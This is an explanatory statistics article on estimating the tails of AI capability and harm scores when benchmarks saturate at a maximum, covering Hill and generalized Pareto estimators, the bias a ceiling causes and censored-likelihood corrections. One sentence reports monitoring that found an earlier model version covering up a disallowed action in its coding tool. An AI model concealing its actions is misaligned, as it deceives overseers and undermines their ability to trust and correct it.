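# Estimating the tail of AI capability and harm scores when benchmarks hit their maximum

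## What is a tail, and how is it estimated when no score is capped?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that AI developers and testing bodies use to measure what a system can do, or how much harm its behaviour could cause. Nearly every such scale has a highest possible score, and once a system reaches it, the scores can't show any further ability or severity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a population, provides methods for estimating how often values exceed a given level, even one higher than any yet observed. Statisticians designed these methods for uncapped data such as floods and insurance claims. Adapting them to a capped scale changes one term of the calculation, so this section starts with the uncapped version.

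The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem at the end of 2026. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into its hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. The range separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but it can't rank the Astra models against each other or show how much harder a network either could break.

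More runs would not help once a model reaches the maximum score. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, the model solved every challenge in all ten trials, so its mean score over 350 trials was the maximum. A capped benchmark can hide a large gap between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were hard to tell apart on benchmarks where both scored near the top. Newer benchmarks, with room above the best scores, then showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

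Even on a scale without a maximum, the mean is the wrong summary for questions about extremes. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) points out that almost every safety or quality benchmark for language models reports a mean, although the rare worst cases follow different mathematics. Insurers learned this from their own claims. *Extreme Values* (Smith and Weissman) describes 393 claims from a multinational oil company over fifteen years. The average claim was 7.6 units, but the largest was 776, or 26% of the total, and the ten largest made up 55%.

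Two populations can also have the same mean but very different tails. Suppose two sets of harm scores both start at 1 and average 2. In the first set, the excess over 1 follows an exponential distribution, and in the second, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x². A score above 10 then occurs about once in 8,100 cases in the first set and once in 100 in the second.

### Latent values, ceilings and populations

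The *latent value*, X, is the capability or severity that the scale would record if it had no maximum. The *ceiling*, M, is the highest value the scale can record, so the recorded score is the smaller of X and M. A score of M is *right-censored*, meaning the evaluator knows only that X is at least M.

The term "censoring" comes largely from medical statistics. *Statistics of extremes under random censoring* (Einmahl, Fils-Villetard and Guillou, 2008) uses data on 2,843 Australian AIDS patients, of whom 1,761 had died when observation ended. For the rest, the data give only a minimum survival time. The cut-off differs from patient to patient, whereas a benchmark usually imposes the same maximum M on every score.

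*Truncated* values, by contrast, are missing from the data entirely, so even their number is unknown. Insurance data can be censored or truncated, and *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) distinguishes the two. If a policy pays out only up to a limit, a claim that reaches the limit is still recorded, but its true cost is right-censored. A flood loss cannot exceed the value of all the buildings in the area, so the loss distribution is truncated at that value. If an evaluator deletes every run that hit the maximum score without recording how many were deleted, the censored data become something like truncated data.

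A tail also has to be the tail of some population, and discussions of AI slide between four of them.

- **Models.** Epoch AI's comparison has one observation per system, and there are not many systems.
- **Tasks.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, grades tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take 16 hours or more.
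- **Outputs of a single model.** Zhou collected one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from each model and scored it for toxicity.
- **Real incidents.** Anthropic's monitoring of earlier versions of Mythos Preview found clear cases of the model covering up a disallowed action in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool.

A heavy tail in one of these populations implies nothing about the others, but the populations can still interact. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The shortage of long tasks therefore puts a soft ceiling on models' scores, though this ceiling is in hours, whereas most benchmarks lack real units.

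### Exceedances of a high threshold

A curve that fits the bulk of a population well can be badly wrong about its top thousandth, because very few of the data points lie there. The usual remedy is *peaks over threshold*. The analyst picks a high level u, the *threshold*, and fits a distribution only to the observations above it, the *exceedances*. The observations below u matter only through their count. The analyst still has to choose a distribution for the exceedances, but a theorem from the 1970s narrows that choice to a single family.

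de Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, introduced the idea with a light bulb. The bulb has burned for t hours; how much life does it have left? If lifetimes are exponential, an old bulb has the same prospects as a new one. For other distributions the answer depends on t. But de Haan proved that if the remaining life, suitably rescaled, settles into any fixed shape as t grows without limit, that shape is either exponential or Pareto (a power law).

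The reason is a consistency requirement. An excess over a very high threshold should have the limiting shape, and so should an excess over a threshold a little higher still, after rescaling. Write S(x) for the chance that the rescaled excess is larger than x. De Haan showed that S then has to satisfy

S(x + y + c·x·y) = S(x) · S(y)

for some constant c that is zero or positive. With c = 0 this is the exponential distribution's lack of memory. With c above zero, the quantity 1 + c(x + y + cxy) factors into (1 + cx)(1 + cy), so S turns products into products, and only powers of 1 + cx do that. Those powers are the Pareto family. If the variable has a finite upper end, a third case appears, in which the excess runs out at a fixed point.

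Balkema and de Haan developed the limit laws further in *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (1974), and Pickands turned the idea into a method for estimating the chance of very large future observations in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (1975). According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, as the threshold u rises towards the upper end of the population, the distribution of the excess X − u approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution* (GPD), a family with one parameter for shape and one for scale. Smith and Weissman state that this limit exists if and only if the largest value in a growing sample, suitably shifted and scaled, also has a limiting distribution, and that both limits have the same shape parameter. Pickands writes that this condition "holds for all common continuous distribution functions".

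The theorem gives strong grounds for using a GPD, but it concerns a limit, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular threshold is high enough. The assumption of continuity also matters, because many benchmark scores are counts of solved tasks. In the exponential case, de Haan's proof requires the jumps in a distribution to become negligible relative to the tail beyond them. A geometric count, such as the number of coin tosses before the first head, fails this test at every threshold. Finally, the theorem applies to the latent value X. The recorded score has a point mass at M (a positive probability of equalling M exactly), which no heavy-tailed GPD has.

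### The Pareto estimator

For heavy tails, the chance that an exceedance is more than x times the threshold approaches x^(−1/γ) as the threshold rises (Bladt and Øhlenschlæger, 2026, *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*). Here γ is the *tail index*, and a larger γ means a heavier tail. (Many authors use α = 1/γ instead.) With γ = 0.25, one exceedance in sixteen is more than double the threshold. With γ = 0.5 it is one in four, and with γ = 1 it is one in two.

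The population's variance is infinite when γ is 0.5 or more, and its mean is also infinite when γ is 1 or more. Albrecher and Beirlant report estimates of γ between 0.8 and 1.1 for large marine liability claims, so it is questionable whether these claims have a finite mean.

Suppose now that the power law holds exactly above u. Taking logarithms makes the estimation problem almost trivial. Let E = log(X/u), the *log excess*. For any t above zero,

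P(E > t) = P(X > u·e^t) = (e^t)^(−1/γ) = e^(−t/γ),

which is an exponential distribution with mean γ. Estimating the tail index has become a matter of estimating the mean of an exponential variable. With n exceedances and log excesses E₁, …, Eₙ, the log-likelihood is

−n·log γ − (E₁ + … + Eₙ)/γ,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

γ̂ = (E₁ + … + Eₙ)/n.

The maximum likelihood estimate, γ̂, is the average log excess. It is called the Hill estimator, after Hill (1975), who proposed it in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*. An exponential variable's standard deviation equals its mean, so the standard error of γ̂ is γ/√n.

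For example, suppose the threshold is 10 and five values exceed it: 11, 12, 14, 18 and 40. Their log excesses are 0.10, 0.18, 0.34, 0.59 and 1.39, which average 0.52, with a standard error of 0.52/√5, or 0.23. The value of 40 alone contributes more than half of the sum. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest observations, but they still matter, and they are the ones that a ceiling cuts short.

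Hill's estimator requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution below the threshold u. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* shows this with a likelihood for the whole sample. Each observation above u contributes its density, while each observation below u contributes only the probability of being below it. This likelihood gives the same estimate of the tail index. So the ordinary estimator already accommodates observations known only to lie on one side of a threshold.

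Einmahl and colleagues note that the estimate is also the slope of the *Pareto quantile plot*, which graphs the logarithm of each large observation against the logarithm of how rare it is. A straight line at the top right supports a power law, while a bend there warns that a power law may not hold. In German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, Albrecher and Beirlant find a line that starts off straight and flattens over the fifteen largest values, which they interpret as a sign of an upper limit on losses.

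The estimator assumes that the tail is heavy and measures only how heavy it is. Because it is an average of positive numbers, it is always positive, and so it indicates a heavy tail whatever the data. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 1 has a true tail index of zero, but the estimator returns 0.60 when applied to the values above 1 in a large sample.

### The generalized Pareto distribution and its price

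The GPD drops that assumption. For an excess Y = X − u,

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξ·y/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and ξ is then the same number as γ. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). A negative ξ gives a tail that stops at u + σ/|ξ|. The exact Pareto tail is the special case in which σ = γ·u, so the Pareto estimator amounts to a GPD fit with the scale tied to the threshold. Freeing the scale leaves no closed formula for the estimates, and a computer has to search for the maximum of the likelihood.

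The GPD shape estimate is also less precise than the Pareto estimate. For ξ above −1/2, its standard error is (1 + ξ)/√n, a result Zhou credits to Richard Smith's 1987 work. With a true index of 0.5 and 200 exceedances, the Pareto estimator has a standard error of 0.5/√200, or 0.035, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.57. The GPD shape has a standard error of 1.5/√200, or 0.106, and an interval of 0.29 to 0.71. Matching the Pareto estimator's precision would take nine times as many exceedances. The ratio of the two errors is (1 + γ)/γ, so the relative loss of precision is greatest for tails that are only slightly heavy, where one would most like to know whether they are heavy at all.

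Comparing models takes even more data. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two shapes near zero, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,570 exceedances for each model. If the threshold is the level that 5% of outputs exceed, each model needs 31,400 prompts, which Zhou treats as a lower bound.

Besides allowing ξ to be zero or negative, the extra parameter in the GPD mainly keeps the estimated shape from depending on where the scale has its zero. Adding a constant to every score changes the ratio X/u, which the Pareto estimate uses, but not the difference X − u, which the GPD uses. If we add 10 to each number in the small example, the threshold becomes 20 and the exceedances become 21, 22, 24, 28 and 50. The Pareto estimate drops from 0.52 to 0.32, although nothing about the underlying systems has changed, while a GPD fit would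 return the same shape both times. Money and hours have a natural zero, but many capability and harm scores do not, so a Pareto estimate for those scores depends partly on where zero was placed by convention.

### From the tail index to an extreme quantile

The tail index is seldom what anyone wants for its own sake. The practical question is how bad the one-in-ten-thousand case is, and the answer is an *extreme quantile*, the level exceeded with a stated very small probability. Under a Pareto tail, the fraction q of exceedances that pass a level x is (x/u)^(−1/γ). Solving for x gives

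x = u · q^(−γ).

Here q is a fraction of the exceedances, so a probability p in the whole population must be divided by the share of observations above the threshold to get q. For example, if the threshold u is 10, 5% of outputs exceed it and γ = 0.5, then the level that one output in 10,000 exceeds has q = 0.0001/0.05 = 0.002. That level is x = 10 × 0.002^(−0.5), or about 224.

The formula can extrapolate any distance into the tail, but the error grows with the distance. The error in log x is the error in γ multiplied by log(1/q), which is 6.2 in this example. With γ = 0.4 the level would be 120, and with γ = 0.6 it would be 416. With 200 exceedances and the Pareto estimator, a 95% interval for the level runs from about 145 to 344. The same calculation for the GPD gives roughly 100 to 490, after accounting for the partial offset between its errors in shape and scale. Both intervals assume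 the model is correct above the threshold, so they leave out any uncertainty about the model itself.

### Choosing the threshold

The discussion so far has taken the threshold u as given, but in practice the analyst has to choose it. If u is low, the power law may not describe the scores above it, which would bias the estimate. Raising u improves the approximation but leaves fewer observations to estimate from.

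*Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* puts this in numbers by supposing that the tail is a power law with a correction that fades as x grows:

P(X > x) ≈ c·x^(−α) · (1 + d·x^(−β)).

The size of the correction is d, and β sets how fast it fades. The bias of the Pareto estimate is proportional to d·u^(−β), where u is the threshold. Its variance is γ² divided by the number of exceedances, which shrinks like u^(−α). If α = 2 (so γ = 0.5) and β = 2, doubling the threshold cuts the bias to a quarter, but it also leaves only a quarter of the exceedances, which doubles the standard error.

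Some threshold in between minimises the sum of squared bias and variance, and the notes give a formula for it. The formula requires d and β, which nobody knows, so it is more useful for showing how much extra data helps. At the best threshold, the mean squared error falls in proportion to N^(−2β/(α+2β)), where N is the total sample size. If the correction fades slowly, with β = 0.5 and α = 2, the exponent is −1/3, and ten times as much data only reduces the mean squared error to a little under half its original value.

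The bias of the GPD estimator, however, contains a factor 1 − β, so to this order of approximation it vanishes when β = 1. Adding a constant to a Pareto variable produces this kind of correction, and the GPD's free scale parameter absorbs it. The GPD estimator may therefore be more accurate when the zero of a scale is arbitrary, even though it is noisier.

Since analysts cannot find the ideal threshold, they look for a stable one. They compute the estimate at many thresholds, plot it against the threshold or the number of observations above it, and look for a flat stretch. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger describe most methods in the literature as versions of this search. The search makes sense because if the power law holds above some level, it holds with the same index above every higher level. For the AIDS survival times, Einmahl and colleagues read their plot as quite stable from about 200 or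 350 of the largest observations up to 1,200.

The plot can also reveal when the Pareto estimator is misleading. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, the estimate falls from 0.60 at a threshold of 1 to 0.17 at a threshold of 5 and 0.09 at a threshold of 10, and it never levels off at a positive value. Seeing this takes a lot of data, though, because only about seven observations in a thousand exceed 5.

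Real Hill plots are rarely so clear. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, found the standard version less revealing than their proposed alternative unless the data come from a Pareto distribution, in which case the plot is hardly needed. Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their exceedances, so the curve looks smoother than the uncertainty in the estimates would suggest. With an exact Pareto tail and γ = 0.5, going from the 200 largest observations to the 120 largest typically moves the estimate by about 0.03 by chance, while the standard error at 120 is 0.046. Even where the curve is flat, the estimate can be off by more than the plot's visible variation. The formula γ/√n also does not account for an analyst choosing the flattest stretch after seeing the plot.

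Zhou addresses that last problem by fixing the rule in advance. The threshold is the 95th percentile, and the GPD shape parameter must change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentile points up or down. This kind of rule needs a large sample, because with 200 exceedances the standard error of the shape parameter is twice that tolerance.

The usual response to a poor fit is to raise the threshold, but on a capped scale the ceiling limits how far it can go. Raising the threshold increases the *capped share*, the fraction of exceedances recorded at the ceiling. If γ = 0.5 and the ceiling is 40, the capped share at a threshold of 10 is (40/10)^(−2), or one in sixteen. It rises to one in four at a threshold of 20 and to more than half at 30.

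## How far does a ceiling bias the uncorrected estimate?

An analyst who ignores the ceiling gets a tail index that is too small. If the tail is an exact power law above the threshold, the size of the error follows from the true index γ, the threshold u and the ceiling M. Together they fix the capped share,

π = (u/M)^(1/γ).

Poudyal and Brazauskas (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data*, obtain the same quantity for insurance policies, where the threshold is the deductible (below which the insurer pays nothing) and the ceiling is the policy limit.

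The two usual mistakes are treating every capped score as a latent value of exactly M and leaving the capped scores out.

### Taking capped scores as exact

Under a power law the log excess, E = log(X/u), is exponential with mean γ, and the Pareto estimate is the average log excess. Let L = log(M/u) be the log excess of a score at the ceiling. An analyst who takes capped scores at face value averages the smaller of E and L, and in a large sample this average tends to

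∫₀^L e^(−t/γ) dt = γ(1 − e^(−L/γ)) = γ(1 − π).

The uncorrected estimate of γ is too small by a proportion of exactly π, the share of exceedances that are capped. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, a latent value that reaches the ceiling M exceeds it by γ on average, in logs, however far the ceiling is above the threshold. Recording these exceedances as M discards that excess, which lowers the average over all exceedances by πγ.

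The argument holds even if ceilings differ between scores, as long as each ceiling is unrelated to the latent value. Einmahl and colleagues studied ceilings that vary at random and are themselves heavy-tailed. They showed that the ordinary estimators converge to the index of the recorded data, which in their setting equals the latent index times the uncensored share. In the Australian AIDS data, allowing for censoring changes by about ten years their estimate of the survival time that one patient in 1,000 exceeds.

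The estimate also can't exceed L, whatever the tail, because it is an average of recorded log excesses and none of them can be larger than L. With M = 2u, the estimate is at most log 2, or 0.69, even if the true index is 5. Poudyal and Brazauskas reach the extreme case when they average only claims at the policy limit. That average is the log of the ratio of the limit to the deductible, so it doesn't depend on the tail parameter.

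### Dropping capped scores

Leaving out the capped scores looks more cautious, but it gives a worse estimate. The average over all exceedances, γ(1 − π), is made up of capped scores with weight π and value L, and uncapped scores with weight 1 − π. Removing the capped part leaves

(γ(1 − π) − πL)/(1 − π) = γ − log(M/u)·π/(1 − π).

This is always below γ(1 − π), because the analyst has removed the largest numbers from an average.

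Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) derived the same shortfall in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values* for samples missing some of their top observations. Albrecher and Beirlant give a likelihood equation for truncated Pareto data in which the ordinary estimate equals the index minus this shortfall, with the largest observation in place of M.

As a fraction of γ, both results depend only on the capped share. The table shows how much of the true index survives.

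| Capped share π | Capped scores taken as exact | Capped scores dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Dropping capped scores is worst, relative to counting them as exact values at the ceiling, when few scores are capped. At a capped share of 5%, dropping them lowers the estimated index by 16%, while counting them as exact lowers it by 5%. Near total saturation, the estimate from dropping is about half the other one and tends to L/2, half the log distance between the threshold u and the ceiling. It then depends on where the analyst set u and hardly at all on the tail.

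### The effect on an extreme quantile

The quantile formula, x = u·q^(−γ), has the index γ in its exponent, so a moderate bias in γ can produce a large bias in x. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the ceiling M is 2u, so that 25% of exceedances are capped. The true level that one exceedance in 1,000 passes is 31.6u. Treating capped scores as exact gives an estimated index of 0.375 and a level of 13.3u. Dropping them gives an index of 0.27 and a level of 6.4u.

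These errors may be easier to judge as frequencies. The two estimates place the one-in-1,000 exceedance at 13.3u and 6.4u, but one exceedance in 178 passes the first level and one in 41 passes the second. An evaluator who relies on these estimates will therefore see such events about 6 or 24 times as often as expected. Bladt and Rodionov (2023), in *Censored Extreme Value Estimation*, warn of this kind of underestimate when analysts treat hidden extremes as fully observed. The underestimate grows farther into the tail. For one exceedance in a million, the true level is 1,000u and the two estimates are 178u and 41u.

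The usual standard error, γ̂/√n, does not account for this bias, and a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without removing it. With 200 exceedances, 50 of them capped and treated as exact, the estimate is 0.375 and the 95% interval is 0.32 to 0.43, well below the true value of 0.5.

### When the ceiling is harmless

A few capped scores bias the estimate only slightly if the analyst keeps them in. Treating them as exact causes a bias of γπ, where π is the capped share of the n exceedances, while the standard error is roughly γ/√n. The bias is therefore smaller than the standard error when fewer than √n scores are capped, which is about 14 out of 200 exceedances or about 40 out of 1,570.

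Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010) prove a large-sample version of this in *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*. In one case of their model, every value above M is recorded as M. They show that the ordinary estimator still converges to the true index if, as the sample grows, the exceedances used become a vanishing share of the sample and the expected number of capped values becomes negligible relative to the number of those exceedances. They call the truncation soft if the expected number of values beyond M in the whole sample goes to zero, and hard if it grows without limit.

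Their theory lets the ceiling rise as the sample grows. A benchmark's ceiling is fixed, so an evaluator who keeps adding runs will eventually reach the hard case. Suppose one output in 1,000 reaches the ceiling. A hundred outputs will probably contain no capped score, whereas 30,000 will contain about 30. If the threshold is the top 5% of outputs, those 30 are only 2% of the exceedances. But analysts with more data usually raise the threshold, and the capped share grows to 10% at the top 1% and 50% at the top 0.2%.

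### Why a tail seems to thin as a benchmark saturates

Many analysts set the threshold u at a percentile, as Zhou did with the 95th. If scores rise over time, this rule moves u towards the maximum M and the capped share grows, even if the shape of the latent tail doesn't change.

The table below uses a harm scale with a ceiling of 100, a constant index of 0.5 and a threshold at the top tenth of scores. Each row multiplies all latent values by a constant, which raises the threshold. Every row treats capped scores as exact. The last two columns give the level that one output in 10,000 exceeds.

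| Threshold | Capped share | Estimated index | True level | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 | 10% | 0.45 | 1,000 | 708 |
| 50.0 | 25% | 0.375 | 1,581 | 667 |
| 70.7 | 50% | 0.25 | 2,236 | 398 |
| 86.6 | 75% | 0.125 | 2,739 | 205 |

The estimated one-in-10,000 case falls by more than two-thirds while the latent harm nearly triples. Once a tenth of all outputs reach the ceiling of 100, the threshold is also 100, so every log excess and the estimated index are zero. An evaluator who tracked this estimate from one model to the next would report that extreme harm was becoming rarer.

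The percentile rule produces the trend. With a fixed threshold of 50, the capped share would be 25% as soon as the power law reached down to 50, and it would stay there, because multiplying a Pareto variable by a constant changes how many values exceed 50 but not how they are distributed above it. The estimate would still be wrong, but by the same amount each time.

The conditions for this mistake are common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, with older benchmarks saturated more often. They count a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score observed. That best score can be well below the maximum, so the 29 benchmarks do not necessarily have many scores at M. Still, the finding suggests that evaluators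 who follow one benchmark for years will often face the conditions in the lower rows of the table.

A similar pattern appears within a single dataset when an analyst raises the threshold. Zou and colleagues drew 1,000 values from a Pareto distribution with γ = 2 and deleted the top 100. The plot of the estimate against the number of observations used became a smooth curve with no flat stretch. By the formula for dropped scores, the estimate should be about 0.6 from the largest 100 remaining values, 1.1 from the largest 300 and only 1.5 from all 900.

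The estimate for an exponential tail shrinks in the same way, so an analyst could easily mistake a heavy tail with a missing top for a light one. Zou and colleagues found the curve for an exponential sample less smooth, but the difference is subtle and hard to judge by eye. A GPD fit can be even more misleading, because the pile-up of scores at the ceiling can make the latent distribution appear to have an endpoint there. This happened in Zhou's fit, which gave a shape of about −1 for one model.

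### Comparing two groups

The percentile rule can also produce different estimated tail indices for two models tested on the same day, even when their true indices are equal. Suppose both have γ = 0.5 on a scale that stops at 100, and model B's latent harm is double model A's at every percentile. If A's top tenth starts at 25, B's starts at 50. About 6% of the scores in A's top tenth are capped, compared with 25% in B's, and the estimated indices are 0.47 for A and 0.375 for B.

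With 1,570 exceedances from each model, this gap is about six standard errors, so it would be highly significant in a conventional test. Anyone who reads a smaller index as a sign of a safer model would wrongly conclude that B is safer, although B is twice as harmful throughout. The estimated one-in-10,000 levels are 637 for A and 667 for B, while the true levels are 791 and 1,581.

A common threshold removes this false difference, but the ceiling still shrinks real differences. Suppose one model has an index of 0.5 and another has an index of 1, with M = 2u for both. Treating capped scores as exact gives estimates of 0.375 and 0.50, which shrinks the gap from 0.5 to 0.125. Dropping capped scores gives 0.27 and 0.31. The order is still right, but detecting such a small gap takes far more data. If the models took different benchmarks, with different ratios of ceiling to threshold, even the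 order could be wrong.

### When the tail is not exactly Pareto

All these results assume that the power law continues unchanged beyond the ceiling. To see what happens otherwise, let H(v) be the average log excess over a level v. Under an exact power law H(v) equals γ at every level above the threshold. For other tails it varies, and taking capped scores as exact gives

H(u) − π·H(M).

The first term is what the estimator would return without a ceiling. The second is the loss caused by the ceiling, which depends on how the unobserved latent values above M are distributed. The loss is smaller than the capped share suggests if the tail gets thinner above M, and larger if it gets heavier.

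For example, take an exponential distribution with mean 1, a threshold of 1 and a ceiling of 2. The ceiling caps 37% of the scores above the threshold, but the estimate falls by only 22%, from 0.60 to 0.46. The true index of an exponential tail is zero, so the ceiling happens to move the estimate closer to the true value.

In a heavy tail, a ceiling lowers the Pareto estimate, and shifting the scores by a constant also changes it. Subtracting a constant raises the estimate, which partly offsets the effect of the ceiling, while adding one lowers the estimate further. If the scale has no natural zero, an evaluator can't tell whether the two errors are offsetting or compounding each other.

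Zou and colleagues' result for missing extremes includes a separate term for the distortion that arises when the tail is not an exact power law. For a tail with α = 2 and a correction that fades with β = 2, losing the top half of the exceedances cuts this term to 50% of its usual size, while the part of the estimate that reflects γ falls to 31%. The distortion therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining estimate.

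Estimators that allow for censoring can also be biased. *Penalized bias reduction in extreme value estimation for censored Pareto-type data* (2017) reports that the bias of a censoring-adapted Hill estimator grows as the share of uncensored observations falls, especially for some combinations of tail and censoring distributions.

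## How does the censored likelihood correct the estimate?

A capped score shows only that the latent value is at least M, and maximum likelihood can use that information directly. Each uncapped exceedance contributes its probability density to the likelihood, as in the ordinary Pareto fit. Each capped exceedance contributes the probability that an exceedance reaches M, which is (u/M)^α under a power law, with α = 1/γ.

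Suppose r of the n exceedances are uncapped. The likelihood is then

∏ (α/xᵢ)·(u/xᵢ)^α × (u/M)^(α(n − r)),

where the product runs over the uncapped scores. Let S be the sum of all n log excesses, with each capped score counted at L = log(M/u). Taking logarithms, and leaving out a term that doesn't involve γ, gives

−r·log γ − S/γ.

The ordinary log-likelihood has n where this one has r, and nothing else differs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

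γ̂ = S/r.

An analyst who treats capped scores as exact computes the same sum S but divides it by n instead of r. The censored estimate is therefore the uncorrected estimate divided by the uncapped share, r/n. The uncorrected estimate tends to γ(1 − π), so dividing it by the uncapped share recovers γ. On the harm scale whose estimated index fell from 0.45 to 0.125 as scores rose, the censored estimate is 0.50 at every stage.

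The same arithmetic applies to light bulbs with exponential lifetimes. If a test of 200 bulbs stops while 50 are still burning, the estimated mean life is the total hours burned by all 200, including those 50, divided by the 150 failures.

Albrecher and Beirlant give this estimator for ceilings that vary between observations, so each capped score enters as its own log(Mᵢ/u). The ceilings must still be unrelated to the latent values, and they warn that liability insurance often breaks this condition, because large claims take longer to settle and so are more likely to be incomplete at the time of analysis. If a ceiling is below the threshold u, nobody can tell whether a score capped there exceeds u. Albrecher and Beirlant therefore use the Kaplan–Meier method from survival analysis to estimate the share of the population above u. With a single ceiling above u, counting the scores above u is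 enough to estimate that share.

### The precision of the corrected estimate

Poudyal and Brazauskas show that in large samples the censored estimate of α has variance α²/(n(1 − π)). γ̂ has the same relative error, so its standard error is about γ/√r, where r is the number of uncapped exceedances.

Suppose 50 of 200 exceedances are capped at M = 2u, and the log excesses sum to 75. The capped scores contribute 50 × 0.693, or about 34.7, to that sum. The uncorrected estimate divides 75 by all 200 exceedances, which gives 0.375. The censored estimate divides 75 by the 150 uncapped exceedances, which gives 0.50, with a standard error of 0.50/√150 = 0.041. Under the censored fit, one exceedance in 1,000 is above u × 1,000^0.5, or 31.6u, with a 95% interval of about 18u to 55u. The uncorrected fit puts this level at 13.3u, with an interval of 9u to 19u.

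The ceiling has reduced precision surprisingly little. If the evaluator had seen all 200 latent values, the interval would have been 20u to 51u. But both intervals assume that the power law continues above M, where it can't be confirmed from the scores.

Raising the threshold u increases the standard error more on a capped scale than on an uncapped one, because r counts only the scores between u and M. Suppose γ = 0.5, the ceiling M is 40, and 900 scores exceed a threshold of 10. About 844 of these are uncapped, and the standard error is 0.017. Raising the threshold to 30 leaves 100 scores above it, of which only 44 are uncapped, and the standard error rises to 0.075.

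### Few uncapped scores

In small samples the censored estimate tends to be too high, because a sample that happens to contain few uncapped scores has a small r in the denominator. With 20 exceedances, the estimate is about 3% too high on average when 25% of them are capped, and about 25% too high when 75% are capped. In the second case, γ/√r is no longer a reliable measure of the uncertainty.

If every exceedance is capped, r is zero and the likelihood is e^(−nL/γ). This keeps rising as γ grows, so a heavier tail always fits better and the estimate doesn't exist. With 20 exceedances, this happens in about one in 300 samples at a capped share of 75%, and about one in eight at 90%.

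When all n exceedances are at the ceiling, it's better to report that the tail index can't be estimated than to report a lower bound, because the bound reflects the choice of u at least as much as the data. The bound is nL/3, since any γ below that would give less than a 5% chance of finding all n exceedances at the ceiling. For ten capped scores, it rules out values below 2.3 if M = 2u, but only values below 0.35 if the analyst sets the threshold at 0.9M.

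### The generalized Pareto version

The GPD needs the same change. For uncapped excesses yᵢ = xᵢ − u, and with D = M − u, the censored log-likelihood is

−r·log σ − (1 + 1/ξ)·Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ) − ((n − r)/ξ)·log(1 + ξD/σ).

Together, the first two terms are the log density of the uncapped excesses. The last term adds the log probability that an excess reaches D, once for each capped score.

The censored likelihood removes one of the worst effects of a ceiling at M, which is that the tail appears to end at M. A fit with its endpoint at M would give the capped scores a probability of zero, so if any score is capped, any fitted endpoint must lie above M.

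The censored likelihood doesn't make the shape easy to estimate. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of extreme human lifespans, states that if excesses over u follow a GPD with scale σ and shape ξ, then excesses over a level v units higher follow a GPD with the same shape and with scale σ + ξv. The shape is therefore the rate at which the scale grows as the level rises, and we can observe that growth only between u and M. With γ = 0.5 and M = 2u, the scale only doubles over that range, and few scores lie near the top of it, so a slightly larger σ with a smaller ξ fits nearly as well.

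The Pareto estimator avoids this problem by assuming that the scale equals γu. The rate at which scores thin out just above the threshold then determines γ, so the analyst doesn't need to observe how that rate changes higher up.

The difference is large. The table gives large-sample standard errors for 200 exceedances from an exact Pareto tail with γ = 0.5.

| Capped share | Ceiling | Pareto index | GPD shape |
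|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| 10% | 3.2u | 0.037 | 0.147 |
| 25% | 2u | 0.041 | 0.228 |
| 50% | 1.4u | 0.050 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 1.15u | 0.071 | 1.7 |

At a capped share of 25%, the GPD's 95% interval for the shape runs from 0.05 to 0.95, or from a barely heavy tail to one with an almost infinite mean. The GPD would need 31 times as many exceedances to match the Pareto estimator's precision, compared with nine times without a ceiling. At a capped share of 50%, the interval also includes zero and negative shapes.

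These figures also assume that the numerical search for the maximum likelihood succeeds. In *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data*, Janotti, Pedroso de Lima and Henriques-Rodrigues (2026) warn that direct likelihood fits can become numerically unstable under substantial censoring, and that the shape parameter is especially sensitive. They instead estimate the rate at which observations end within successive intervals, then fit the tail model to those rates. This may make the computation more stable, but it doesn't add observations from above the ceiling.

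Making an estimate independent of the scale's zero point therefore reduces its precision far more when the scale has a ceiling than when it doesn't.

### Scores on a coarse grid

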